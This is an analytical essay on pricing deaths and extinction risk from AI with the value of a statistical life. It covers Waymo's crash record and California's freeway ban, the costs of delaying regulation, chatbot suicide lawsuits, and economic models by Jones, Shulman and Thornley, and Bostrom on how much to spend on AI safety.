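Economic growth may not strengthen the case for restricting deployment, because restrictions reduce output. In the example of the $1.5 billion product, doubling its contribution to output without changing the number of deaths raises the threshold from $12.5 million to $25 million. If AI's contribution grows by 10% a year and the VSL by 3%, restricting AI becomes harder to justify each year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that growth raises the value of safety relative to consumption in its model if richer people care less about extra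 services, but not if every unit of services counts equally at all dates.

A rejected rule is worth reassessing when incomes, costs or the number of users change. A rule that requires testing is more likely to pass the second time than a rule that limits use.

### Where the comparison with a pandemic fails

An epidemic slows down as people become immune, so a late lockdown protects few people. An AI product that kills 40 people a year can keep doing so indefinitely, so a late rule still protects everyone who would use the product afterwards. Companies fix defects and people learn to recognise scams, which has partly the same effect as immunity. But criminals learn too, so the harm won't necessarily fade by itself.

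The pandemic planner could also treat a year of restrictions as a temporary measure until a vaccine arrived. AI has no comparable end date, so a restriction has to be worth its cost every year, or the regulator has to guess when a safety fix will arrive.

Governments can lift a lockdown and impose it again. Similarly, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers. But if the company lets anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can't recall them. A regulator that raises the opening level for such a model can't reliably lower it later, so waiting has a value that the formula leaves out.

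Both the pandemic model and the decision rule assume a single planner, but many governments and companies make decisions about AI. Suppose 25 countries of equal size use the same AI system, and a $100 million test would avert 100 deaths a year, four in each country. At a VSL of $10 million, the test is worth $1 billion to all the countries together but only $40 million to each one. A government that counts only its own citizens will refuse to pay for the test, even though it is worth more than it costs to the countries as a group. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives this problem as one reason to expect governments and markets to spend too little on reducing extinction risk. Competition between companies may add to the problem. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis, finds that teams racing to build powerful AI may invest less in safety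 than a single planner would, although a team with a large lead may be able to invest the right amount.

Counting the deaths may be the hardest part. Doctors could test for Covid-19, and statisticians could compare total deaths with those of earlier years. But if a man dies after a chatbot tells him that his chest pain is harmless, his death certificate will probably list a heart attack as the cause. If officials trace only a quarter of the deaths that a rule would avert, a rule that costs $6 million per death averted will appear to cost $24 million. That is more than any official American value of a statistical life, so they will reject it. Officials can also underestimate the cost per death averted if they blame AI for deaths that would have happened anyway, or overlook deaths that AI prevents, as it may in driverless cars.

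Researchers can estimate deaths without identifying each victim, as they do for air pollution. For AI, they could compare users with similar people who don't use it, though this will become harder as non-users become rare. They would also need records that companies have little incentive to keep. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents can help plaintiffs win lawsuits against them. They want governments to require incident reports and monitoring after release, and argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt such rules quickly, even if it can be a reason to postpone restrictions on what developers may do. Reporting rules may prevent few deaths directly, but without them regulators may never have a usable estimate of deaths to multiply by the VSL.

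## AI that both causes and prevents deaths

Driverless cars should be the easiest case for pricing deaths from AI, because companies must report crashes, the cars log every mile, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. But driverless cars may kill some people while saving others whom human drivers would have killed, so a rule that keeps them off the road can increase deaths.

### Waymo's record

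Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in five American metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. They also had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

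Waymo has an interest in the result, and some of its choices affect the numbers. It takes human crash rates from police records, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

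The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage, so it is not completely independent. Still, two teams using different methods found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes.

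Neither study shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 2.8 deaths. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than average, they would have a 6% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo concedes that it has too few miles to test deaths separately. Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably kill fewer people than human drivers do, but this is an inference from injuries.

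Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews this crash and 77 other serious ones between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of the 78, someone else ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they mostly stopped in the wrong place or for too long. The VSL formula values a death the same whoever is to blame, but blame affects how many deaths a rule can avert, because better software can't do much about drivers who run into a car waiting at a red light.

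### The freeway ban

In October 2025 a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and stopped in the right-hand lane. Two other vehicles collided when one tried to get around it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, but nobody died. Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not count crashes like this one, because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo.

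On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, and that safety problems had now halted its California freeway service twice in 2026. Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before the rides can resume.

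The ban averts deaths only if Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than whatever replaces them. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will probably still travel, and many of them will travel with a human driver. Nobody has published enough freeway data to compare the risks, so the regulator had to act without an estimate of deaths averted. The 82% figure doesn't settle the question, because a car can be very good on city streets and still be dangerous around road workers at 65 miles an hour. The absence of injuries so far doesn't settle it either, since one car driving into a work crew could kill several people.

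### RAND's case for early deployment

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American think tank RAND modelled how delaying automated cars would affect road deaths, before there was any record like Waymo's. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios. In one, automated cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of miles driven faster, in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

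Early deployment saves more lives partly because it starts twenty years sooner. Kalra and Groves also assumed that automated cars improve by driving, so keeping them off the road slows their progress. Across 500 scenarios, early deployment always saved more lives in the long run, and usually in the short run. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and stated that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the work.

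These scenarios are now out of date. No one could buy such a car in 2020, but Waymo launched a public taxi service in Phoenix that year, and its cars have since proved much more than 10% safer, at least for injuries. Waymo therefore hardly faces a choice between slightly safer cars now and nearly perfect ones in twenty years, though companies with weaker technology may. The modelling is still useful because its logic also applies to much shorter delays.

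### A rule that delays safer cars

Suppose a safety rule prevents 10% of the deaths in crashes involving automated cars but delays the spread of those cars by one year. About 36,000 people die on American roads each year. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimated 36,640 deaths for 2025, and deaths fell slightly in the first half of 2026.

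We assume that automated cars take over another 2% of all driving each year, the average pace in RAND's early scenario, and that they cause 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The 80% figure is generous because it extends Waymo's injury record to deaths and to the whole country. Under that assumption, road deaths would fall from 36,000 to 7,200 a year if automated cars did all the driving.

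Without the rule, the cars' share of driving rises from 2% in the first year to 20% in the tenth. These shares add up to 110%, or 1.1 years' worth of the nation's driving. With the rule, the share is zero in the first year and reaches 18% in the tenth, for a total of 0.9. Over the ten years,

deaths caused by the delay = (1.1 − 0.9) × 28,800 = 5,760

deaths averted by the rule = 0.9 × 10% × 7,200 = 648

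The rule therefore causes 5,112 more deaths than it prevents. In the decision rule, deaths averted is now a negative number:

net benefit = VSL × (−5,112) − cost of the rule

No VSL can make this positive. The extra deaths amount to a loss of $12 billion at the British value of about $2.4 million, and $73 billion at the American transport value of $14.2 million. People who put a high value on life had reason to favour strict rules in the earlier examples, but here they have the strongest reason to oppose one. The same would be true of requiring seat belts on school buses if NHTSA was right that higher bus prices would push children into cars, which are more dangerous.

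### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well, and fairly ordinary changes reverse it. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Deaths caused by the delay | Deaths averted by the rule | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5,760 | 648 | −5,112 |
| Rule removes 95% of automated-car deaths | 5,760 | 6,156 | +396 |
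| Delay lasts one month | 480 | 780 | +300 |
| Cars are only 20% safer than people | 1,440 | 2,592 | +1,152 |
| Cars are 20% more dangerous than people | −1,440 | 3,888 | +5,328 |

Whether the rule saves lives depends mostly on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If they are less than about 31% safer, the rule saves lives even with a full year's delay. If they are 80% safer, it would have to prevent 89% of the deaths that automated cars are still involved in. That would be hard for any rule, because most serious crashes begin with somebody else's mistake. A rule can therefore be justified for a new company with an unproven system but not for one with Waymo's record.

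A regulator can more easily control the length of the delay. With the original assumptions, the rule saves lives if it delays the cars by less than about seven weeks. A regulator who let the cars spread while companies worked towards compliance could avoid most of the delay and keep most of the benefit.

When a regulation prevents more deaths than it causes, the VSL again affects whether it is worth adopting. If the version with a one-month delay costs $3 billion over the ten years, it costs $10 million per death averted. It would pass a cost-benefit test at the transport department's VSL of $14.2 million but fail at the health department's low value of $6.6 million.

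The choice of ten years also affects the result. A delay stops causing deaths once the cars have finished spreading, while a permanent rule keeps preventing them. If the cars' share of driving levels off at 80% after 40 years, the lives saved by the original rule match those lost to the delay after about 60 years. But few analysts would trust a forecast of road deaths in the 2080s, and discounting would give lives saved then much less weight than those lost early on.

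Human drivers are becoming safer too. Traffic deaths fell 14%, from 42,721 in 2022 to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. If they fell by another 14% and automated cars became no safer, the automated cars' advantage would shrink only from 80% to about 77%.

A rule might also protect the technology from a backlash over its accidents. Kalra warned that the backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the best time to deploy was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Suppose in the example that, without the rule, a scandal might keep automated cars off the road for the first three years, which would cause 15,552 more deaths over the decade. If the rule eliminates that risk, it saves lives overall when the chance of the scandal would otherwise be above about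 one in three. That chance seems high for a company with Waymo's injury record, but California's freeway ban shows how quickly a few incidents can lead to restrictions.

### Deaths from the cost of regulation

Some critics of regulation argue that rules kill people even when they delay nothing useful, because they make people poorer. People with less money may buy less healthy food or do without a home security system, and some of them will die sooner. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, applied this argument to AI in *Important question*, its response to draft White House instructions for federal agencies that use AI. CEI urged the agencies to count deaths from lost income in their AI impact assessments.

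The cut-off is simple to derive. Let *K* be the loss of income that leads to one extra death, which CEI calls the "value of an induced death". A rule that costs *C* then causes *C* ÷ *K* deaths, and if it averts *D* deaths directly,

net lives saved = *D* − *C* ÷ *K*

which is positive only if *C* ÷ *D* is less than *K*. A rule whose cost per death averted is above *K* kills more people than it saves. This test compares lives with lives, so it also applies to people who refuse to put a price on a death.

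CEI puts *K* at about $75 million and acknowledges that estimates vary. *The Cost-per-Life-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999) puts it at $15 million, or roughly $30 million in today's money. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) puts it at a little over $100 million.

One way to estimate *K* starts from the VSL. If people would have spent a fraction *m* of their lost income on reducing their own risk of death, and each VSL's worth of that spending averts one death, then

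*K* = VSL ÷ *m*

With a VSL of $14.2 million, a *K* of $75 million implies that people spend about 19% of any extra income on staying alive, and a *K* of $142 million implies 10%. Since nobody spends all of an extra dollar on safety, *K* should always be larger than the VSL. A rule that fails the induced-death test will therefore also fail an ordinary cost-benefit test that counts only deaths, so the new test adds nothing for a regulator who uses the VSL. A rule can, however, pass the induced-death test and fail the cost-benefit test. NHTSA estimates that school bus belts cost $23 million to $36 million per equivalent life saved, which is above the VSL but below a *K* of $75 million.

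CEI's example is a regulation that costs $1 billion and saves 50 lives after five years. At $75 million per induced death (*K*), the cost leads to about 13 deaths, so the rule prevents far more deaths than it causes. CEI then supposes that three-quarters of the money would otherwise have gone into investments earning 7% a year, while *K* grows by 2% a year. It concludes that after about ten years the growing loss cancels out all 50 lives saved, but that doesn't seem to follow. After ten years the forgone money would be about $1.7 billion and *K* about $91 million, which gives 19 induced deaths. On these inputs it takes more than 30 years to reach 50. The comparison is also lopsided because it counts decades of growth in the lost investment but not what the 50 survivors would earn and invest.

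Poor people die younger on average, but it is hard to establish how much of this is caused by low income, because illness also makes people poor, and education affects both income and health. A study that attributes the whole difference to income will set *K* too low and overestimate the number of induced deaths. That number also depends on who loses the money. If an AI rule reduces the wealth of shareholders who already have all the medical care they want, it may cause hardly any deaths, while the same amount taken from low-paid workers could cause several. Much of what a company spends on compliance also becomes somebody's wages, so not all of the cost is lost income.

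An ordinary cost-benefit analysis already counts every dollar that a rule costs, including the money people would have spent on their own safety. Adding the induced deaths, each priced at the VSL, counts that money twice. With *K* at $75 million and the VSL at $14.2 million, this raises the apparent cost of a $1 billion rule to about $1.19 billion. Induced deaths should instead be counted when comparing the lives a rule saves with the lives it costs.

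CEI points out that many AI rules have costs even though they are not meant to save lives. But some of these rules also prevent financial losses. If the costs cause deaths by reducing people's income, then preventing losses should save lives, and a rule that prevented $1 billion of damage from cyberattacks would save about 13. Lost income probably does cause some deaths, but an analyst would have to count both the deaths a rule causes this way and the deaths it prevents. For most AI rules, there are no good estimates of either the costs or the losses prevented.

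### Medical AI and chatbots

Comparing the risk of two products requires the number of deaths and a measure of use for each. Even with cars, one of these is often missing. Among crashes serious enough to report to the police, IIHS found 50 involving Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company. It couldn't calculate crash rates because neither company published its driverless mileage. Apollo Go, which operates in China, has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, according to Understanding AI, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data.

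For medical AI, both numbers are usually missing. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of deaths involving medical devices, including software, but warns that these reports can't show how often a device causes harm. Doctors may not report a death or may not realise that software contributed to it. The reports also omit the number of patients the software served, so ten reported deaths could come from a dangerous system used on a thousand patients or an excellent one used on ten million.

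The right comparison is also harder to choose. In a hospital, it is the care patients would have received without the AI, including their doctors' mistakes. For somebody who can't afford a doctor, it may be no care at all. The same diagnostic program could therefore cause deaths in one place and prevent them in another, and a rule restricting it everywhere would have opposite effects on the two groups.

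Randomised trials can solve the comparison problem, because researchers give the AI to some patients and not to others. But the trials are seldom large enough to measure the AI's effect on deaths. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients would normally die during a trial, and the AI reduces that rate by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1.5 million patients in each group. Trials of AI therefore tend to measure something more common, such as how many tumours doctors find, and an analyst has to guess how many deaths that prevents.

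The problem is more extreme with chatbots. Families in the United States have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, alleging that conversations with the companies' chatbots contributed to the suicides of relatives, some of them teenagers. A court can decide from the records of one case whether a company was at fault. But lawsuits can't establish how many such deaths there are, since most families will never see the conversations and few will sue. Nor can they establish how many people a chatbot talked out of suicide or persuaded to seek help.

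OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people. Even a small effect on their risk of suicide could matter a great deal, but the estimate doesn't show whether the chatbot raised or lowered that risk. People in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a high suicide rate among heavy users wouldn't prove that the chatbot had caused it. The effect also depends on where each person would otherwise have turned, which might have been to a friend, a helpline, a search engine or nobody.

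If a chatbot had 100 million users, and 10 in 100,000 of them died by suicide each year, which is close to the world rate, there would be 10,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising the risk by 1% would cause 100 more deaths a year, valued at $1.4 billion using the American transport VSL, and lowering it by 1% would prevent as many. But the total would vary by about 100 from year to year by chance alone, so one year's figures couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases, even if officials knew about every death.

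Suppose a rule requires the company to improve how the chatbot responds to people in crisis, at a cost of $50 million a year. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the rule would be justified if it averted four deaths a year, which it could well do. But a change of 4 in 10,000 would be too small to detect by counting deaths, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as clinicians' ratings of the chatbot's replies, and guess how many lives better replies would save.

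## Pricing the risk of human extinction from AI

The deaths priced so far happen one at a time or in limited numbers, and could be counted with good records. Some researchers think advanced AI could also kill everyone. Economists call the probability of human extinction, or of a comparably permanent catastrophe, existential risk. This risk has no recorded frequency, but we can apply the VSL to a guess at its probability. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 1% chance of dying from it. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

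Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this arithmetic to ask how much a society should spend on making AI safer. His benchmark is Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people and to which the United States responded by giving up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If giving up 4% of GDP was reasonable for Covid-19, spending at least as much to make AI safer might be reasonable too.

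The benchmark shows that a rich country can bear a cost of this size, but not that the cost was justified, as Jones concedes. At $10 million per life, 4% of GDP was worth paying if it averted roughly 115,000 American deaths, which it may well have done. But people knew that staying at home would slow a virus, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what spending on AI safety would achieve.

### Consumption or safety

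In Jones's model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. A single danger arrives after *T* years, ten in the main case. If the person survives it, the rest of their life is worth *V*. They choose *x* to make this as large as possible:

*u(c)* + (1 − *δ(x)*) × *β* × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction they get from consumption, *δ(x)* is the probability of extinction, and *β* discounts the future by 1% a year. At the best *x*,

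*u′(c)* = −*δ′(x)* × *β* × *V*

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy. If the right side is smaller even when *x* is zero, the person should spend nothing.

The risk falls with spending according to

*δ(x)* = (1 − *φ*) × *δ*₀ + *φ* × *δ*₀ × exp(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* measures how fast money removes it. Jones's main case sets *δ*₀ at 1% and *φ* at one half, and assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

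A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million is about 180 years of average American consumption. Jones reduces this to about 120 years to account for discounting and for the ten fewer years a 40-year-old will have left when the danger arrives. His main case gives no weight to future generations.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption changes the answer.

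| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |

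Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied several of these inputs at once, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2% and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. Allowing initial risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7% of GDP and cut the share of simulations with zero spending to 12.8%.

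These results have not changed since the first drafts. Jones presented the same simulation figures in August 2025. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, again reports an average slightly above 8%.

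### When spending nothing is best

Applying the risk function to the first dollar of spending gives a simple test. Let *ξ* be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and let *WTP* be the willingness to pay to remove all of it, measured in years of GDP. Spending nothing is best if

*ξ* × *T* × *WTP* < 1

In the main case, *WTP* is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Willingness to pay is proportional to both the VSL and the initial risk, so the left side falls to the threshold of 1 if either falls by two-thirds, to a VSL of about $3.3 million or an initial risk of about 0.33%.

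This test uses an approximation that is poor when *ξ* is as high as one half. The exact formula replaces *ξ* with −ln(1 − *ξ*), which is 0.69 instead of 0.5. The left side becomes about 4.2, and the thresholds fall to about $2.4 million and 0.24%.

Spending nothing on safety can be best even for someone who values life highly. The left side of the approximate test would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%, or 0.6 if money were only a fifth as effective as in the main case. Some of Jones's simulations combine a risk close to zero with safety spending that achieves almost nothing, and in those the money is better spent on consumption.

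### A mismatch of units

The recommended spending is too high for the assumptions behind it. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The benefit is worth about 41% of a year's GDP, roughly a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years before the danger as one period, so it measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP. But it measures the value of life in years of consumption. In ten-year units, a $10 million life is worth 18 periods of consumption instead of 180. Correcting this removes *T* from the test:

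*ξ* × *WTP* < 1

The left side is then 0.3 in the main case, or 0.42 with the exact formula. The first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best policy in Jones's main case is to spend nothing. The threshold for spending anything rises to a VSL of about $24 million, above even the health department's high value of $21.5 million, or to an initial risk of about 2.4%. With Jones's original ranges, the share of simulations in which spending nothing is best would rise from a third to more than four-fifths.

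Large spending is still justified if the risk is larger. With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten, so optimal spending becomes 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Those two risks are the median estimates from the survey of AI researchers. Jones's conclusion holds at either of them, but not at a risk of 1% unless safety spending is more effective than Jones assumed.

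Spending could easily be more effective than the main case assumes. The main case extrapolates from what an entire year's GDP would achieve, but the first few billion dollars might do far more good per dollar because the cheapest measures come first. Jones ended the August 2025 presentation with a more modest proposal to spend a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. At $10 million per life, a year of that spending is worthwhile if it averts at least 10,000 expected American deaths, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 1 in 34,000. Under the main case's assumptions, it would achieve less than half of that reduction, but those assumptions are guesses, and somewhat more optimistic ones would make the spending worthwhile.

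### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Philosophers and economists who want governments to prevent extinction often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that this appeal is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending. They consider AI together with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their argument has five premises.

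1. An American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. Shulman and Thornley take this from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade, and a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people.
2. A package of preventive measures would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years.
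3. The package would lower the probability of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. Lowering it by that much saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a VSL of $7 million, the low end of the transport department's range for 2021, these are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
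5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share is worth about $517 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even if the calculation ignores future generations and foreigners. Shulman and Thornley don't calculate a threshold value of life, but the premises imply that the package is worth its cost at any VSL above about $4.3 million, or $5.4 million if only people now alive count. It would therefore be worth its cost at every official American value, but not at the British value of about $2.4 million.

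Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk than 0.1. With a 0.5-point reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Very little of the money is for AI. The largest items are biodefence programmes and a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for dangerous organisms. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which on their cautious valuation pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a much smaller reduction than the whole package needs to achieve, and it is the relevant threshold for a government deciding only what to do about AI.

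### Guessing the risk and the effect of spending

Most objections to these arguments are about the probabilities. Ord's figures are personal judgements about events that have never happened, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They also acknowledge evidence that AI researchers' answers to such surveys change implausibly with the wording of the question. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari praises the paper's simple analysis but points to huge uncertainty about the underlying numbers.

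Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because the argument often holds as long as the risk is above some low value. This is a good reply, and they could go further. The calculated benefits depend only on how much the package lowers the risk, not on the level of risk in the first premise. If the true risk were 0.3% per decade, a package that removed a third of it would be just as valuable as one that lowered a higher risk by the same 0.1 percentage points.

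The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that all fit what is known about ours. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment explains what the premise means, but it isn't evidence that the premise is true.

Jones's model shows how much depends on this number. The $400 billion package equals about 1.3% of annual US GDP. On Jones's main assumptions, spending that much would lower the extinction risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points, more than twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different dangers, and neither is based on the measured effect of actual spending.

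A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, raised a sharper version of this objection. Many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If some of them are right, spending could increase the risk, which Jones's risk function rules out. One answer is to fund measures that are unlikely to backfire, but people in the field would probably disagree about which those are.

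Shulman and Thornley have a better reply for pandemics, because a government can justify their pandemic measures without forecasting extinction. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and one estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. AI has not caused a disaster of comparable size, so the case for spending on AI safety depends much more on judgement.

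Even a government that accepts the numbers may leave the spending to others. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) calls Jones's core conclusion "incontrovertible" but notes that Jones does not say who would spend the money. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a coalition of countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for the United States alone.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

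A government can spend on safety on the assumption that powerful AI will arrive. It could also restrict the use of AI, but would then lose the growth that AI brings. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that growth is worth. In the simplest version, running an advanced AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by exp(*gT*), while the probability of surviving falls to exp(−*δT*). Jones sets *g* at 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, and tries extinction risks (*δ*) of 1% and 2% a year, which he describes as made up.

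Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* but loses everything with probability *δ*, so the best policy is to keep running the AI until

*v* = *g* ÷ *δ*

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. With an extinction risk of 1% a year, *g* ÷ *δ* is 10, so society should use AI until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

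How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, doubling somebody's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they are. When *γ* is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed.

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
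|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In the model, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive when *γ* is 1, but only a 4% chance when *γ* is 2. Even infinite consumption would not raise the 4% much, because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is 2, and people near it have little to gain from being richer and a lot to lose by dying. Poorer people are further from the ceiling, so they have more reason to take the gamble.

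If the extinction risk is 2% a year, *g* ÷ *δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so the best policy is never to switch the AI on, whatever the value of *γ*. With Jones's figures for consumption and remaining life, a complete ban is best at any VSL above about $8 million when the risk is 2% a year, and above about $16 million when it is 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds cases in which people would prefer that nobody develop AI able to transform the economy.

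People would accept a higher extinction risk if AI also made them live longer. Faster growth might bring cures for cancer and heart disease, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In the version that Jones summarised in the August 2025 slides, people with a *γ* of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25% if AI halved ordinary mortality, compared with 2% or less without the medical benefit. From a selfish point of view, dying from AI is no worse than dying of cancer, so people should care about their total risk of death. A regulator who counted only AI's effect on output would leave out longer lives, which may be AI's largest benefit.

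### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only their interests count. He compares the years of life they might gain with the years they might lose, so he doesn't use a VSL. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

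Suppose people now have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching now is better than never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

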